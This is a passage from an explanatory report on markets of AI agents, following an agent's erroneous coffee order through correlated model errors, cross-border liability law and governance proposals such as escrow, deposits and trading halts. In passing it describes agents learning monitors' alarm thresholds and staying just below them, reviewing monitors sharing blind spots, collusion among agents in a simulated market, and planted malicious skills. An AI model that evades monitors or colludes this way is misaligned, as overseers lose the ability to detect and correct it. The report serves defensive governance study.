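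A shared model is an obvious reason for *r* to rise. If a thousand roasters' agents run on one model, a hidden instruction that fools one of them will probably fool many others, and a faulty update reaches them all at once. A shared protocol also raises *r* where it is ambiguous or where everyone uses the same software to read it. If that software misreads dates, agents built on different models will all get the delivery date wrong. Shared information can raise *r* too, as in the trading test by Ross and colleagues, where every agent read the same false comments. Their figures imply a correlation of almost 0.5 between different models' trading errors, though these were errors of judgement about price rather than outright failures.

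Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that in families of questions on which at least three models had failed, the hardest question received 61% of the wrong answers on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's errors had fallen on a random question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one of its four questions. Models got that question wrong in 78 of 108 tries, while the other three together received 11 wrong answers. The selection of questions probably exaggerates this pattern, since each question was included only if at least one model had got it wrong.

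Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models also shared many errors with models from other companies. If this remains true, *q* will fall as models improve while *r* stays high, so a market will have fewer bad days, but those days will still involve many agents at once.

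Shared errors also weaken the checks that companies use to catch mistakes. Suppose that one agent writes the coffee order and a second reviews it, and that each gets it wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will miss a problem in one order out of 10,000. The general formula is

*q*² + *rq*(1 − *q*)

so with a correlation of only 0.1, both fail in about one order out of 920. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the buyer could do considerably worse than that. A simple program that multiplies bags by weight and compares the total with the order would miss many other problems, but it would be unlikely to share the model's blind spots.

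Variety also has a drawback, because some companies would have to use a model that isn't the best available. Suppose that a mix of models raised the failure rate from 1% to 1.5% but cut the correlation from 0.1 to 0.03. An average of 150 agents would fail each day instead of 100, but the standard deviation of the daily failure rate would fall from 3.1 percentage points to 2.1. That might be better for the market as a whole, but each roaster would still have good reason to choose the model that fails least often.

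## Which law applies when an agent causes harm abroad?

Several countries' laws can apply to a single mistake by an AI agent. Contract law decides who must pay for an unwanted order, and privacy, payment and AI laws add separate duties for the companies involved. An agent's actions normally bind the company that uses it. The law is much less clear about when that company can get out of the deal or make the agent's developers share the loss.

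Suppose the German roaster wants the 30-bag trial lot for €10,980, but its agent orders 300 bags by mistake. At €6.10 a kilo, they cost €109,800. The order is within the agent's spending limit, which is €150,000 this time, and every link in the delegation chain is valid, so the exporter's agent accepts it within seconds.

### Is there a contract, and whom does it bind?

The UN's commission on international trade law, UNCITRAL (2025), has written a Model Law on Automated Contracting for cases like this. A model law has legal force only in countries that enact it. Kern observes that UNCITRAL's earlier instruments on electronic commerce do not address autonomous actions by AI.

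Under article 5, a court can't refuse to recognise a contract only because no human reviewed it. The roaster therefore can't avoid the contract just by showing that nobody in Hamburg saw the order, though it can still rely on other grounds, such as fraud. The model law also covers systems that may respond differently to the same input.

Article 7 determines whom the agent bound. The parties can agree in advance on how to attribute the agent's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the agent, who controlled its settings and who stood to gain from the order. Here, all three point to the roaster. The agent itself can't be responsible, because UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal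 rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

### Can the roaster get out of the deal?

Article 8 of the model law, which is optional, covers unexpected actions. Under it, the exporter can't rely on the order if the roaster could not reasonably have expected its agent to place it and the exporter knew, or should have known, that the roaster did not expect it.

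The second condition is harder for the roaster to meet. A container holds about 320 bags, so an order for 300 looks normal to a seller who has never dealt with this buyer. The roaster would have a better case if its agent had asked for a "trial lot" earlier in the conversation, or if it had bought 30 bags every month for two years.

It is also unclear what "knew" means when the exporter also acts through an agent. Singapore's courts faced a simpler version of this problem after a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, caused trades at about 250 times the market price in 2017. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the trader that had gained from them, sued. The Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020. Because B2C2's software always did the same thing with the same input, the majority looked at what its programmer had known, and found that the programmer had not known of a mistake.

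That approach works badly for a language model because its developers know nothing about this coffee order. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a company's state of mind from how it designed and ran its system, but left the matter to judges. If the exporter's agent logged that 300 bags looked like an error, but no employee read the log, a court would have to decide whether the exporter "knew" this.

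Companies can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing on their own rules first. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, offer draft clauses for this, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted. They give three definitions of an "unexpected outcome":

- an action outside the limits written into the contract
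- an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected
- an action that departs from the limits the user set in its own system.

The first is the easiest to apply. If the contract capped each order at 50 bags, both sides could see that 300 was too many. The third would let the roaster rely on a setting that the exporter had never seen. One version of the clauses lets the roaster choose whether to accept an unexpected order, as long as it gives prompt notice. If coffee rose 5% in the meantime, the roaster could keep the 300 bags and gain €5,490, but if the price fell, it could cancel. It seems fairer to use a version in which the roaster loses its right to object if it delays. These clauses bind only the companies that sign them, so they suit regular partners and trading platforms better than strangers.

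### Whose law, and whose court?

The model law doesn't determine which country's law governs the sale. If the contract names one, courts will usually respect that choice. If it doesn't, a German court would start from the EU's Rome I Regulation, under which the law of the seller's country normally governs a sale of goods. Here that means Kenyan law, even though the faulty agent belonged to a German company.

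The choice of law could greatly change how much the roaster owes. In common-law systems such as Kenya's, a mistake by one side rarely undoes a contract unless the other side knew or should have known about it. If the roaster refused the coffee and the exporter could resell it for only €5.50 a kilo, the exporter could claim the difference of €10,800. Under German law, someone who made a declaration by mistake can sometimes cancel it if they act promptly, even if the other side noticed nothing, but must pay the costs the other side incurred by relying on the deal. If the exporter had spent only €2,000 on preparing the shipment, the roaster would owe much less. It is not settled whether this rule covers an agent's bad decision as well as simple writing errors.

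The exporter can sue the roaster in Germany, where the roaster is based. It may also be able to sue in Kenya, but a German court would enforce a Kenyan judgment only under certain conditions, including that Kenya would enforce a German one. Arbitration is usually more practical. Both countries belong to the 1958 New York Convention, which requires courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards with few exceptions, and standard coffee contracts commonly provide for arbitration.

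The roaster's contracts with the model company and the payment network probably name other laws and courts, such as California's and Singapore's. So one mistaken order could lead to three separate disputes, and the judges might disagree about what went wrong.

### Who bears the loss?

The roaster is both the user and the deployer because it runs the agent for its own business. The table also includes a software company that built the agent on the American model.

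| Party | Why it might have to pay | Likely position on the coffee order |
|---|---|---|
| Roaster | Its agent placed the order | Pays first, unless a rule on mistakes releases it |
| Software company | The agent did not work as promised | Depends on its contract, which probably limits what it owes |
| Model developer | The model was defective, or the developer was careless | Hard to prove, and its terms of service probably limit claims |
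| Payment network | It let through a payment that it should have stopped | Probably owes nothing, since the order was within the agreed limit |

UNCITRAL leaves the last three to other law. The model law identifies the person behind an action but doesn't deal with liability or with companies that supply the system as a service. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, won't help the roaster either, because they compensate people for injuries and for damage to private property or data, not companies for bad purchases. Rajah & Tann, a law firm in Singapore, also lists how to share liability for autonomous agents' actions as an open question.

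In practice, the loss will tend to stay with the roaster, which is least able to inspect the model. The roaster therefore has good reason to set tighter limits, but the developer has little reason to fix the fault. American courts may change this. In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal court in 2024 let a claim proceed that a company selling AI software to screen job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its safeguards for highly capable models, though that case concerns danger to the public rather than bad purchases.

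Some lawyers would make whoever deploys an agent strictly liable for the harm it causes, so that victims need not prove carelessness. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) objects that companies could not use agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure this risk. The paper also argues that a company can't excuse itself by calling its agent unpredictable, since published incidents have shown that agents exceed their instructions. Strict liability would matter most to victims who have no contract with the deployer, such as a shipping line whose booking system the agent overloaded. The exporter has a contract with the roaster, so it doesn't need to prove that the roaster was careless.

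### AI laws that apply at the same time

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and any company in the EU that uses an AI system in its work. It also covers companies outside the EU if their system's output is used there. The Act therefore covers the roaster and the American developer, and it may cover the exporter too, because the roaster uses the offers that the exporter's agent writes.

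The exporter's position is less certain if it sells to a trader in Dubai who forwards the agent's documents to Hamburg. The exporter never intended the documents to reach Germany, but the trader's customer used them there. As *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope Part 2* (2024) points out, an introductory passage of the law covers output "intended to be used" in the EU, but the article itself is worded differently. The article carries more legal weight, so the exporter can't safely rely on its intentions.

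A company covered by the law may still have few duties. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those used in employment, education and access to essential services. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* also includes safety components of products, such as AI that operates robots or medical devices. An agent that only buys coffee probably isn't high-risk. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with their own duties.

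Singapore has chosen guidance over binding rules for AI agents. In January 2026, its government launched a framework that MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the first in the world to give companies comprehensive guidance on deploying agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA, the authority that wrote the framework, updated it in May with case studies and advice on multi-agent systems.

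IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) bears more directly on the coffee order than the AI Act does. Under it, companies remain accountable for what their agents do and should settle in their contracts what each supplier owes. A human should approve irreversible actions and unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice as long as normal. An order for ten times the usual amount would presumably count as unusual. The roaster has no legal duty to follow this advice, but the exporter's lawyers could cite it as evidence of what a careful company does.

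*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) notes that China requires companies to file certain algorithms with its internet regulator, and that amendments in force since January 2026 extended the foreign reach of its Cybersecurity Law. The paper describes the American approach as deregulatory, with tension between the states and the federal government, and a voluntary risk framework from NIST as the main working standard. American law still reaches abroad through statutes such as the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities order an American company to hand over data it stores in another country.

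### When a log can't leave the country

Data rules create some of the sharpest conflicts, because the records that help explain an agent's mistake often contain personal information. The AI Act leaves the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, fully in force. Under the GDPR, a company can send personal data outside the EU only under certain conditions, such as when the EU has found that the other country protects data adequately or the recipient signs approved contract terms.

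The conflict is manageable in the coffee dispute. An arbitrator in Nairobi might want the agent's log, which includes messages from the roaster's employees. The GDPR allows transfers that are necessary for a legal claim, so the roaster could send the part about this order and leave out the rest.

Now suppose the roaster has a Shanghai office whose agent screens applicants for jobs in Hamburg. Because this is a high-risk use, from December 2027 the roaster will have to keep the agent's logs for at least six months and cooperate with regulators who investigate it. But if the logs are stored in China, Chinese privacy law forbids the roaster to give the applicants' data to foreign courts or enforcement agencies without official approval. If a German regulator asks for the logs and China refuses permission, the roaster can't obey both laws.

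It could reduce the problem by arranging in advance for the Shanghai office to keep the applicants' names and send Hamburg a record of the agent's decisions that identifies applicants only by code number. A German regulator could then check whether the agent treated similar applications alike, but could not contact the people it rejected. Coded records can still count as personal data, so even this arrangement might need to satisfy China's export rules.

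### Two proposals for closing the gap

Blycha and colleagues want to build the law into the systems that agents use. They argue that existing protocols can show that an agent has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted its authority. They call this the legal attribution gap.

Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture would record each agent in an independent registry and tie it to an identified legal person. A digital legal document, cryptographically linked to the agent, would contain the rules the agent must follow. Software would check each action against those rules when the agent attempted it. The document could also include a "legal context clause" that applies the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. If the roaster's document required approval for any order above 50 bags, the software could stop the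 order for 300 before it reached Nairobi. The roaster could also revoke the agent's authority.

This would be very useful as evidence and as a brake. But the legal gap is narrower than Blycha and colleagues suggest, because UNCITRAL's article 7 already provides a rule for who is responsible for the coffee order. Proving the facts quickly is the bigger problem. The legal context clause would also depend on which country's law applied, and the roaster and the exporter could argue about that for months. Computers can check a rule such as "no more than 50 bags" much more easily than terms such as "reasonable" or "in good faith". Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture depends on good drafting and can't control participants outside it, and they leave practical testing as an open question. A German registry would also help in Nairobi only if Kenya accepted its entries, which is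 as much a political problem as a technical one.

Kurtz and Krawiecka address the company that has to obey several countries at once. Their Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy is a framework for managing the identities that agents and other software use. It covers six areas:

- creating and retiring identities
- proving them
- controlling access
- assigning responsibility
- checking suppliers
- coordinating the rules of different countries.

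For the last of these, Kurtz and Krawiecka map a company's duties under EU, American and Chinese rules side by side and identify conflicts they call irreconcilable. A company with such a map could discover the problem with its Shanghai logs before a regulator asked for them, and move the system or change what it records. But no internal policy can make contradictory laws compatible, so the company may still have to give up a use of AI in one of the countries. Such a map also needs constant updating. Theirs, published in April 2026, gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's main high-risk duties, but the EU postponed those duties three months after publication.

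Their evidence for the scale of the problem is weaker than the map. They blame an "ungoverned automated agent" for losses of $5.4 billion to $10 billion in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. The cause was a faulty update from a security company that its customers had good reason to trust. Better identity records would have shown whose software it was but would not have prevented the crashes.

### Reporting an incident abroad

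The roaster's mistake may be one of many. If a faulty update made agents at a thousand companies each place one bad order an hour, they would place 6,000 bad orders before a warning arrived six hours later. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers high-risk systems, so it probably would not require anyone to report bad coffee orders.

In a cross-border system, the exporter or the roaster could first report the order, the time, the agent's identifier and its model version. The software company and the model developer would check whether other customers had the same problem. A shared body would then warn everyone who used that version, without revealing who had bought the coffee. Countries would need a common report format and rules about who could see the details.

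Bengio and colleagues think rival companies and countries could both want shared incident reporting, and compare it to competing aircraft manufacturers pooling accident data. Under international aviation rules, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can send representatives. The aim is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Companies that report AI incidents would need similar protection from blame, because a roaster that expects the exporter to use its report in a lawsuit will say as little as possible. An agent's mistake is also harder to locate than a plane crash, since the order came from Hamburg, the model may have run in Virginia and the exporter accepted in Nairobi.

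### Undoing a payment and undoing a disclosure

Rollback suits payments fairly well, because bank money is a ledger entry and an equal payment back restores both balances. If the roaster reported the mistake in time, the Singapore network could ask the exporter's bank to hold the money, compare the payment with the roaster's authorisation, and return it if the exporter agreed or the network's rules allowed it. This would be even easier if the money were still in escrow.

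The chances of recovering money fall quickly once it moves on. The thieves who stole $81 million from Bangladesh Bank in 2016 passed much of it through casinos in the Philippines, and the bank got back only about $15 million that year. IMDA treats payments, sent messages and permanent deletions as irreversible, and advises human approval for all of them. That is a sensible default for a company that can't count on a foreign bank to cooperate.

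Returning the money doesn't cancel the contract, either. If the coffee order is binding, the roaster still owes €109,800 after the network has returned the payment. Singapore's courts held that the exchange Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. A network therefore needs its customers to agree in advance on when it may undo a transaction.

A disclosure is much harder to reverse. Suppose the agent also sent the exporter a file with the roaster's maximum prices and its employees' home addresses. The exporter can delete its copy, but the roaster can't verify that no other copy exists, and nobody can make the exporter's staff forget the prices. A court in Kenya could order them not to use the file, but the roaster would have to detect any breach. The roaster can make some leaked information useless, for example by changing a password or setting new price limits, but the home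 addresses will probably stay accurate.

These remedies depend on somebody noticing the mistake, and the tools for that are still weak. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, judges that methods for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour are less mature than those for identifying agents and letting them communicate. This is expert opinion, not a measurement, but the paper gives a specific reason. Monitoring mostly takes place inside individual systems, although standards for recording agents' activity are beginning to appear. The roaster's monitor can detect that its agent ordered 300 bags, and the exporter's can detect that 300 bags is a normal order, but neither can detect that the roaster wanted 30.

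## How could whole economies of agents be kept orderly?

Each company can watch its own agents, but nobody in the coffee trade watches every company's agents. Four recent papers propose rules or institutions for a whole market of agents. One has working code for contracts and payments, the others are mostly conceptual, and none reports a large-scale trial. Some of the mechanisms they rely on, such as escrow and trading halts, have long been used in human markets.

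### Markets that arise by accident or by design

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies agent markets by two properties. The first is whether a market is intentional, set up by people for a purpose, or emergent, growing out of many separate decisions to use agents. The second is permeability, or how easily trouble spreads between the market and the human economy. The paper predicts that, without intervention, a huge, permeable market will emerge by accident. The coffee sale already takes place in an emergent, permeable market, since nobody designed the market in which the two agents meet, and a bad order costs real money immediately.

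Their main example of the danger is the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that they attribute to automated trading. One way to contain such a crisis is to give agents their own currency. Agents could trade in it at high speed, while people could exchange it for euros only through a controlled channel. But a completely sealed market would be useless to a roaster that needs coffee, and no company can decide alone how sealed the market is. If one roaster offered only agent currency while its competitors offered euros, exporters would sell to the competitors.

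Tomašev and colleagues also suggest auctioning scarce resources, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Everyone starts with the same amount of agent currency, so a rich company's agent can't simply outbid a poor one's. Suppose a farmers' cooperative and a large exporter each get 100 credits to bid for two loading slots at Mombasa. The cooperative values Monday's slot at 80 credits and Friday's at 10, while the exporter values them at 40 and 25. The cooperative's agent wins Monday for 50 credits, and the exporter's agent wins Friday for 10.

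| | Value of own slot and leftover credits | Value of the other's slot and leftover credits |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 80 + 50 = 130 | 10 + 90 = 100 |
| Exporter | 25 + 90 = 115 | 40 + 50 = 90 |

Neither would prefer the other's position, so the result passes what Dworkin called the envy test. Equal credits don't make the agents equally good at bidding, though, and the auction leaves out anyone without an agent. A dishonest company could also register fifty fake exporters and collect 5,000 credits. Tomašev and colleagues would require proof that each account belongs to a different person, for example through an iris scan. That would work for private customers, but exporters are companies, so the auction would need a reliable company register instead.

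*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that agents have open standards for connecting to tools, paying and identifying themselves, but none for allocating scarce resources, which it treats as the main gap. Its author is affiliated with AbleBlox, a company developing one of the market designs in the paper, and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

An agent market could also be set up to serve a shared goal, an arrangement Tomašev and colleagues call a mission economy. For example, a government might pay credits for cutting emissions from coffee shipping and leave agents to find the routes and loads that save fuel. Critics of such missions in human economies say officials oversimplify problems, favour particular companies and harm other goals, such as growth in poorer countries. Agents might also find ways to earn the credits without cutting emissions.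 Tomašev and colleagues would therefore start with small supervised pilots, such as running a university's electricity grid or sharing water among farms in one district.

### Layered safeguards for a capable crowd

A group of agents may be able to do things that none of its members can do alone. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, may first appear as such a group, which they call a patchwork AGI. In their small-scale example, four agents produce a financial report. One finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a fourth coordinates the work and writes the summary. A developer could test each agent thoroughly and still know little about the group, especially if the agents found each other on an open market.

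They propose four layers of protection:

- market rules, such as verified identities, deposits and trading halts
- minimum standards for each agent, including a reliable way to stop it
- constant monitoring by software and trained people
- outside regulation, including liability, insurance and international agreements.

Several of these measures limit how far trouble can spread. Each agent would run in its own closed environment, and the market would consist of sub-markets connected by slow, monitored gateways. An agent that looks up coffee prices, for example, couldn't directly call one that makes payments. If a group of agents suddenly took a large share of the computing power or began creating new agents very quickly, the market would isolate the group and cap its resources.

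The layers protect best if they fail for different reasons. Monitors that run on the same model as the agents could have the same blind spots, just as a reviewing agent can repeat the buying agent's mistakes.

Safety checks also take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates would let careful agents charge more. They also expect advanced agents to learn what level of activity triggers an alarm and stay just below it, so they propose keeping some triggers secret. Secret triggers are harder to evade, but honest traders can't foresee them, which is a serious drawback in a system meant to be predictable. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are still open research problems.

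### A common layer for contracts and audit

*Foundation Protocol* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest towards building something. Its protocol wraps existing ones, including MCP and A2A, and gives them a common record of who did what. It has four parts, called planes, which cover identity and trust, finding and reaching others, working and trading together, and oversight. People, agents, tools and companies all have the same kind of address and keys, so a human's approval and an agent's order can pass through the same system.

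The 30-bag trial order for €10,980 would go roughly like this:

1. The two agents exchange short descriptions and open a session with a budget ceiling of €12,000.
2. They draft a contract. If either side changes the terms, both must approve it again.
3. A third party, called the arbiter, activates the contract and freezes the roaster's money in escrow.
4. The exporter reports delivery. The roaster can accept it, ask for corrections a limited number of times or open a dispute.
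5. Once the roaster accepts, the arbiter pays the exporter and signs a receipt.

Software checks every message before it reaches an agent. It can reject payments above the budget or messages from a sender that writes too often, and any check can hold a message until a human decides. The arbiter signs a snapshot of the contract at each step and includes a fingerprint of the previous snapshot, so anyone can detect a later change to the history.

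This would make disputes much easier to reconstruct, but the record contains only what the parties reported. A signed receipt for 30 bags doesn't prove that the coffee is fresh, and the arbiter would still need someone in Hamburg to open a bag. Liu and colleagues have published code, mainly for developers, that works with AI products such as Claude Code. They report no test with large numbers of competing agents.

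### The institutions that agents lack

In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) thinks that agents also need the equivalent of courts, legislatures and schools. The argument draws on the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that any lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, settle conflicts and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these four functions into four more, which gives sixteen institutions.

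Ruan then used the list to examine OpenClaw, whose users run their own agents and share skills through an open library, and Moltbook, a social network for those agents. Ruan looked for 64 features, four for each institution on the list, and found public evidence of at most 19% of them. Technical tools were fairly common, but there was almost no active governance, and nothing coordinated the few institutions that existed. Ruan blames these gaps for incidents such as an attack that put 1,184 malicious skills into the library.

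The 19% figure is less precise than it looks, because it depends on Parsons' categories and gives every feature the same weight. Ruan presents the scheme as a design checklist, not a forecast, and accepts that other theories would produce different lists. The checklist helps identify gaps, such as the lack of any body to hear appeals from suspended agents. It doesn't show how to make dishonest agents obey. For that, Ruan relies on economic incentives and cryptography. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which is connected with a blockchain system for governing agents.

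### Making promises expensive to break

A commitment device ensures that someone who makes a promise either can't break it or loses something by breaking it. Escrow does this for the coffee order, since the roaster can't spend the money elsewhere and the exporter can't collect it without delivering.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues would also require agents to put down a deposit, or stake, before they take on risky work. If an independent AI overseer found that an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the victim or to an insurance pool. Suppose that the exporter would gain *G* by shipping stale coffee, and that the overseer would catch it with probability *q*. If the exporter keeps the gain either way, cheating doesn't pay on average when the deposit *S* is large enough that

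*qS* > *G*

If cheating would gain €3,000 and the chance of getting caught is 50%, the deposit must exceed €6,000. At a 10% chance, the deposit must exceed €30,000, far more than the whole order is worth. Few small cooperatives could tie up that much money, so deposits suit promises that are easy to check.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a payments operation in which deposits vary by job, from 2,800 tokens for an agent that keeps records to 4,100 for agents that send payment instructions. Deposits in a system's own tokens may lose their value if many agents on the system fail together, just when victims need compensation.

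Someone must also decide whether the exporter kept its promise. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes AI arbitrators that would read the contract, gather evidence and release the escrow, and parties could appeal to a human. Language models can already do basic versions of this, according to Forethought, but they can't reliably weigh conflicting evidence about the physical world. An arbitrator would need to do that to decide whether coffee went mouldy before or after it was loaded.

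Some experimental evidence suggests that outside penalties work better than instructions. In the framework that *Institutional AI* proposes, a public rulebook lists the states an agent can be in, such as fined or suspended, and what moves it between them. Software outside the agent looks for violations and applies the penalties. A companion experiment, also called *Institutional AI*, tested this in a simulated market where competing agents repeatedly chose how much to produce and could raise prices by producing less. Without rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. A written ban in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference, but outside penalties cut the figure to 5.6%. The result is encouraging for a market that keeps complete records, but a competition authority sees only a fraction of real coffee sales, so it would miss much more collusion.

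### A false report of frost

A circuit breaker automatically slows or stops trading when a warning sign passes a set threshold. Stock exchanges have used them since the late 1980s. For agents, Tomašev and colleagues suggest several levels, from slowing down one group of fast-moving agents to pausing all non-essential activity. Trading would resume once someone had identified the cause. Reid and colleagues propose compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, which would give companies, regulators and other agents more time to respond.

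Suppose that at 9:00 a fake news page reports that frost has destroyed a quarter of Brazil's coffee crop. A thousand agents that buy for coffee roasters read it, and each decides to spend €400,000 on coffee before the price goes up. If nobody intervenes, they will finish buying within ten minutes. Assume that every €10 million of this buying adds 1% to the starting price of €6.10 a kilo, and that the price falls back when the Brazilian authorities deny the report.

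Three safeguards could apply:

- **Spending limit:** each agent can spend at most €150,000.
- **Delay:** each order waits for an hour, and the agent checks the news again before it goes through.
- **Trading halt:** trading stops for an hour each time the price has risen by another 5% of its starting level.

| Safeguard | Highest price if the denial comes at 9:40 | Highest price if the denial comes at 11:00 |
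|---|---|---|
| None | €8.54 (+40%) | €8.54 (+40%) |
| Spending limit | €7.02 (+15%) | €7.02 (+15%) |
| Delay | €6.10 (no change) | €8.54 (+40%) |
| Trading halt | €6.41 (+5%) | €6.71 (+10%) |

The spending limit helps no matter how late the denial comes, and it cuts each roaster's average loss after the price falls back from about €65,000 to about €10,000. But it applies to each agent separately, so if 10,000 agents acted on the report, they could still spend €1.5 billion between them without breaking any limit.

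The delay prevents the rise completely if the denial arrives within the hour, but otherwise only postpones it. A fixed delay also releases all the orders at once. With random delays of up to four hours, about half the orders would go through before a denial at 11:00, and the price would rise by about 20%. If the frost turned out to be real, the agents that waited would pay more than buyers with no delay.

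The trading halt reacts to the price, so it works even if nobody yet knows the report is false. However, it covers only the markets that take part. Agents could keep buying directly from exporters or move to another exchange, so Reid and colleagues would monitor how agents switch between marketplaces. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to buy before it starts.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested similar controls in a simulated share market where language-model agents read a fake headline. When every agent had to confirm the story with other sources, the agents no longer affected the market after the headline. But the check had to cover nearly all of them. When a random quarter of 800 agents were exempt, the headline still crashed the market in 80% to 100% of runs. A voluntary rule that most roasters followed might therefore achieve very little.

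Source checks also made no difference when the price moved first, because the agents then reacted to the price itself. A hard limit that stopped an agent from trading after it had lost 3% of a full position did help. The limit had to stop the agent without selling its holdings, since hundreds of forced sales could push the price down further. When source checks, hard limits and a fast automatic halt were combined, prices fell no further than they would have without AI agents.

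A broker already sees prices and positions, so it can enforce the limits and halts without knowing how an agent's model works. But the controls interfere with normal trading. Agents built on Google's Gemini tended to buy when prices dipped, and the halt stopped them 2.4 times an hour even in a calm market. The controls reduced their trading from 9.8% of their holdings an hour to 4.1%. The controls would be harder to apply to coffee, because many sales are private and no single broker sees them all.

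The frost report could spread from agent to agent as well, if each one that believed it sent an alert to others. Orban (2026), in *Civilizational Metamaterials*, models the spread of errors much as epidemiologists model a disease. Leaving out one correction, the average number of new errors that each error causes is

*R* = β(1 − ρ)(1 − τ)

where β is the number of later decisions that each decision affects, ρ is the chance that a message carries a verifiable history, and τ is the chance that the recipient catches a false claim. If β is 10, ρ is 0.5 and τ is 0.6, each error causes two more and the rumour grows. A rate limit that cut β to 4 would bring *R* down to 0.8, and the rumour would die out. So would raising both ρ and τ to 0.7, which gives 0.9.

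The missing correction lowers *R* further when the two checks overlap. Orban explains this by saying that someone who can get past one check is more likely to get past the other, but that would normally make errors spread more, not less. Nobody has yet tested the model, and Orban proposes a twelve-week trial on panels that review government grants.

The mechanisms therefore have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

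| Mechanism | Use in human markets | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | Long established | Working code, no large trial |
| Trading halts and loss limits | Common in finance | Simulated share market |
| Outside penalties for collusion | Competition law | Simulated market |
| Compulsory delays | A few exchanges, for fractions of a second | Proposal |
| Auctions with equal credits | Rare, though some universities allocate course places this way | Early studies |
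| Detecting a patchwork AGI | None | Proposal |
| Sixteen institutions | Human societies have equivalents | Checklist |

### Central rules or bottom-up bargaining

Most of these designs need someone to write rules for everyone. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* would leave much more to agents that bargain on behalf of individuals. Krier also co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*, so the two approaches are less opposed than they sound.

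The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and its neighbours could reach a private deal if bargaining were cheap and easy. In practice, it costs too much to find everyone affected, negotiate with them and enforce the result, so governments impose general rules instead. Krier thinks agents could do for pennies what now costs $10,000 in legal fees. The British research agency ARIA has a programme based on a similar forecast by Obadia (2026), who describes agents as "our faithful representatives" that negotiate and verify deals cheaply.

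Suppose the Hamburg roaster could earn an extra €900 a night by roasting after dark, but the smell would bother 40 neighbours. A planner doesn't know how much each of them minds, and a ban treats a neighbour with asthma the same as one who is away all winter. Central rules also attract lobbying. Under Krier's plan, each neighbour's agent would privately state the least that neighbour would accept, and software would combine the answers into one offer at a common price. If the highest minimum is €20, the roaster pays each neighbour €20, or €800 in total, and everyone gains.

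Krier says that honesty is the best strategy here, because an exaggerated demand could make the deal fail and wouldn't increase anyone's payment. That isn't always true, because a small exaggeration can raise the payment without ending the deal. If the neighbour with the highest minimum asked for €22, the total would be €880 and the roaster would still accept. At €23 the total would be €920 and the deal would fail. Forethought is more careful, noting that impossibility theorems imply people will sometimes gain by misrepresenting what they want unless the system gives up many good deals. To discourage extreme demands, Krier suggests charging people a regular fee based on the price they claim.

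A harder problem is deciding who starts with the right. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the roaster pays them. If the roaster has a right to roast, the neighbours must pay it to stop, and poor neighbours may not be able to, however much they suffer. Krier accepts that bargaining can't settle this and leaves it to existing law and democratic politics. He would also subsidise agents for people who can't afford them, and use equal votes instead of money for some community decisions.

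Other limits are more serious. A government can break its own bargains because nobody stands above it to enforce them, and Krier's remedy, more transparency and automated auditing, only makes this harder, not impossible. No one can negotiate a fair price with a person who wants to release a deadly virus, either. Krier therefore still wants a state to run the courts, protect basic rights and ban catastrophic acts.

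One reader objected on the Cosmos Institute site, which published the essay, that much of this pricing is already possible and that people hate it. Another argued that some effort is useful because it shows how much someone wants something. For instance, AI has made tailored job applications almost effortless, so employers learn less from them.

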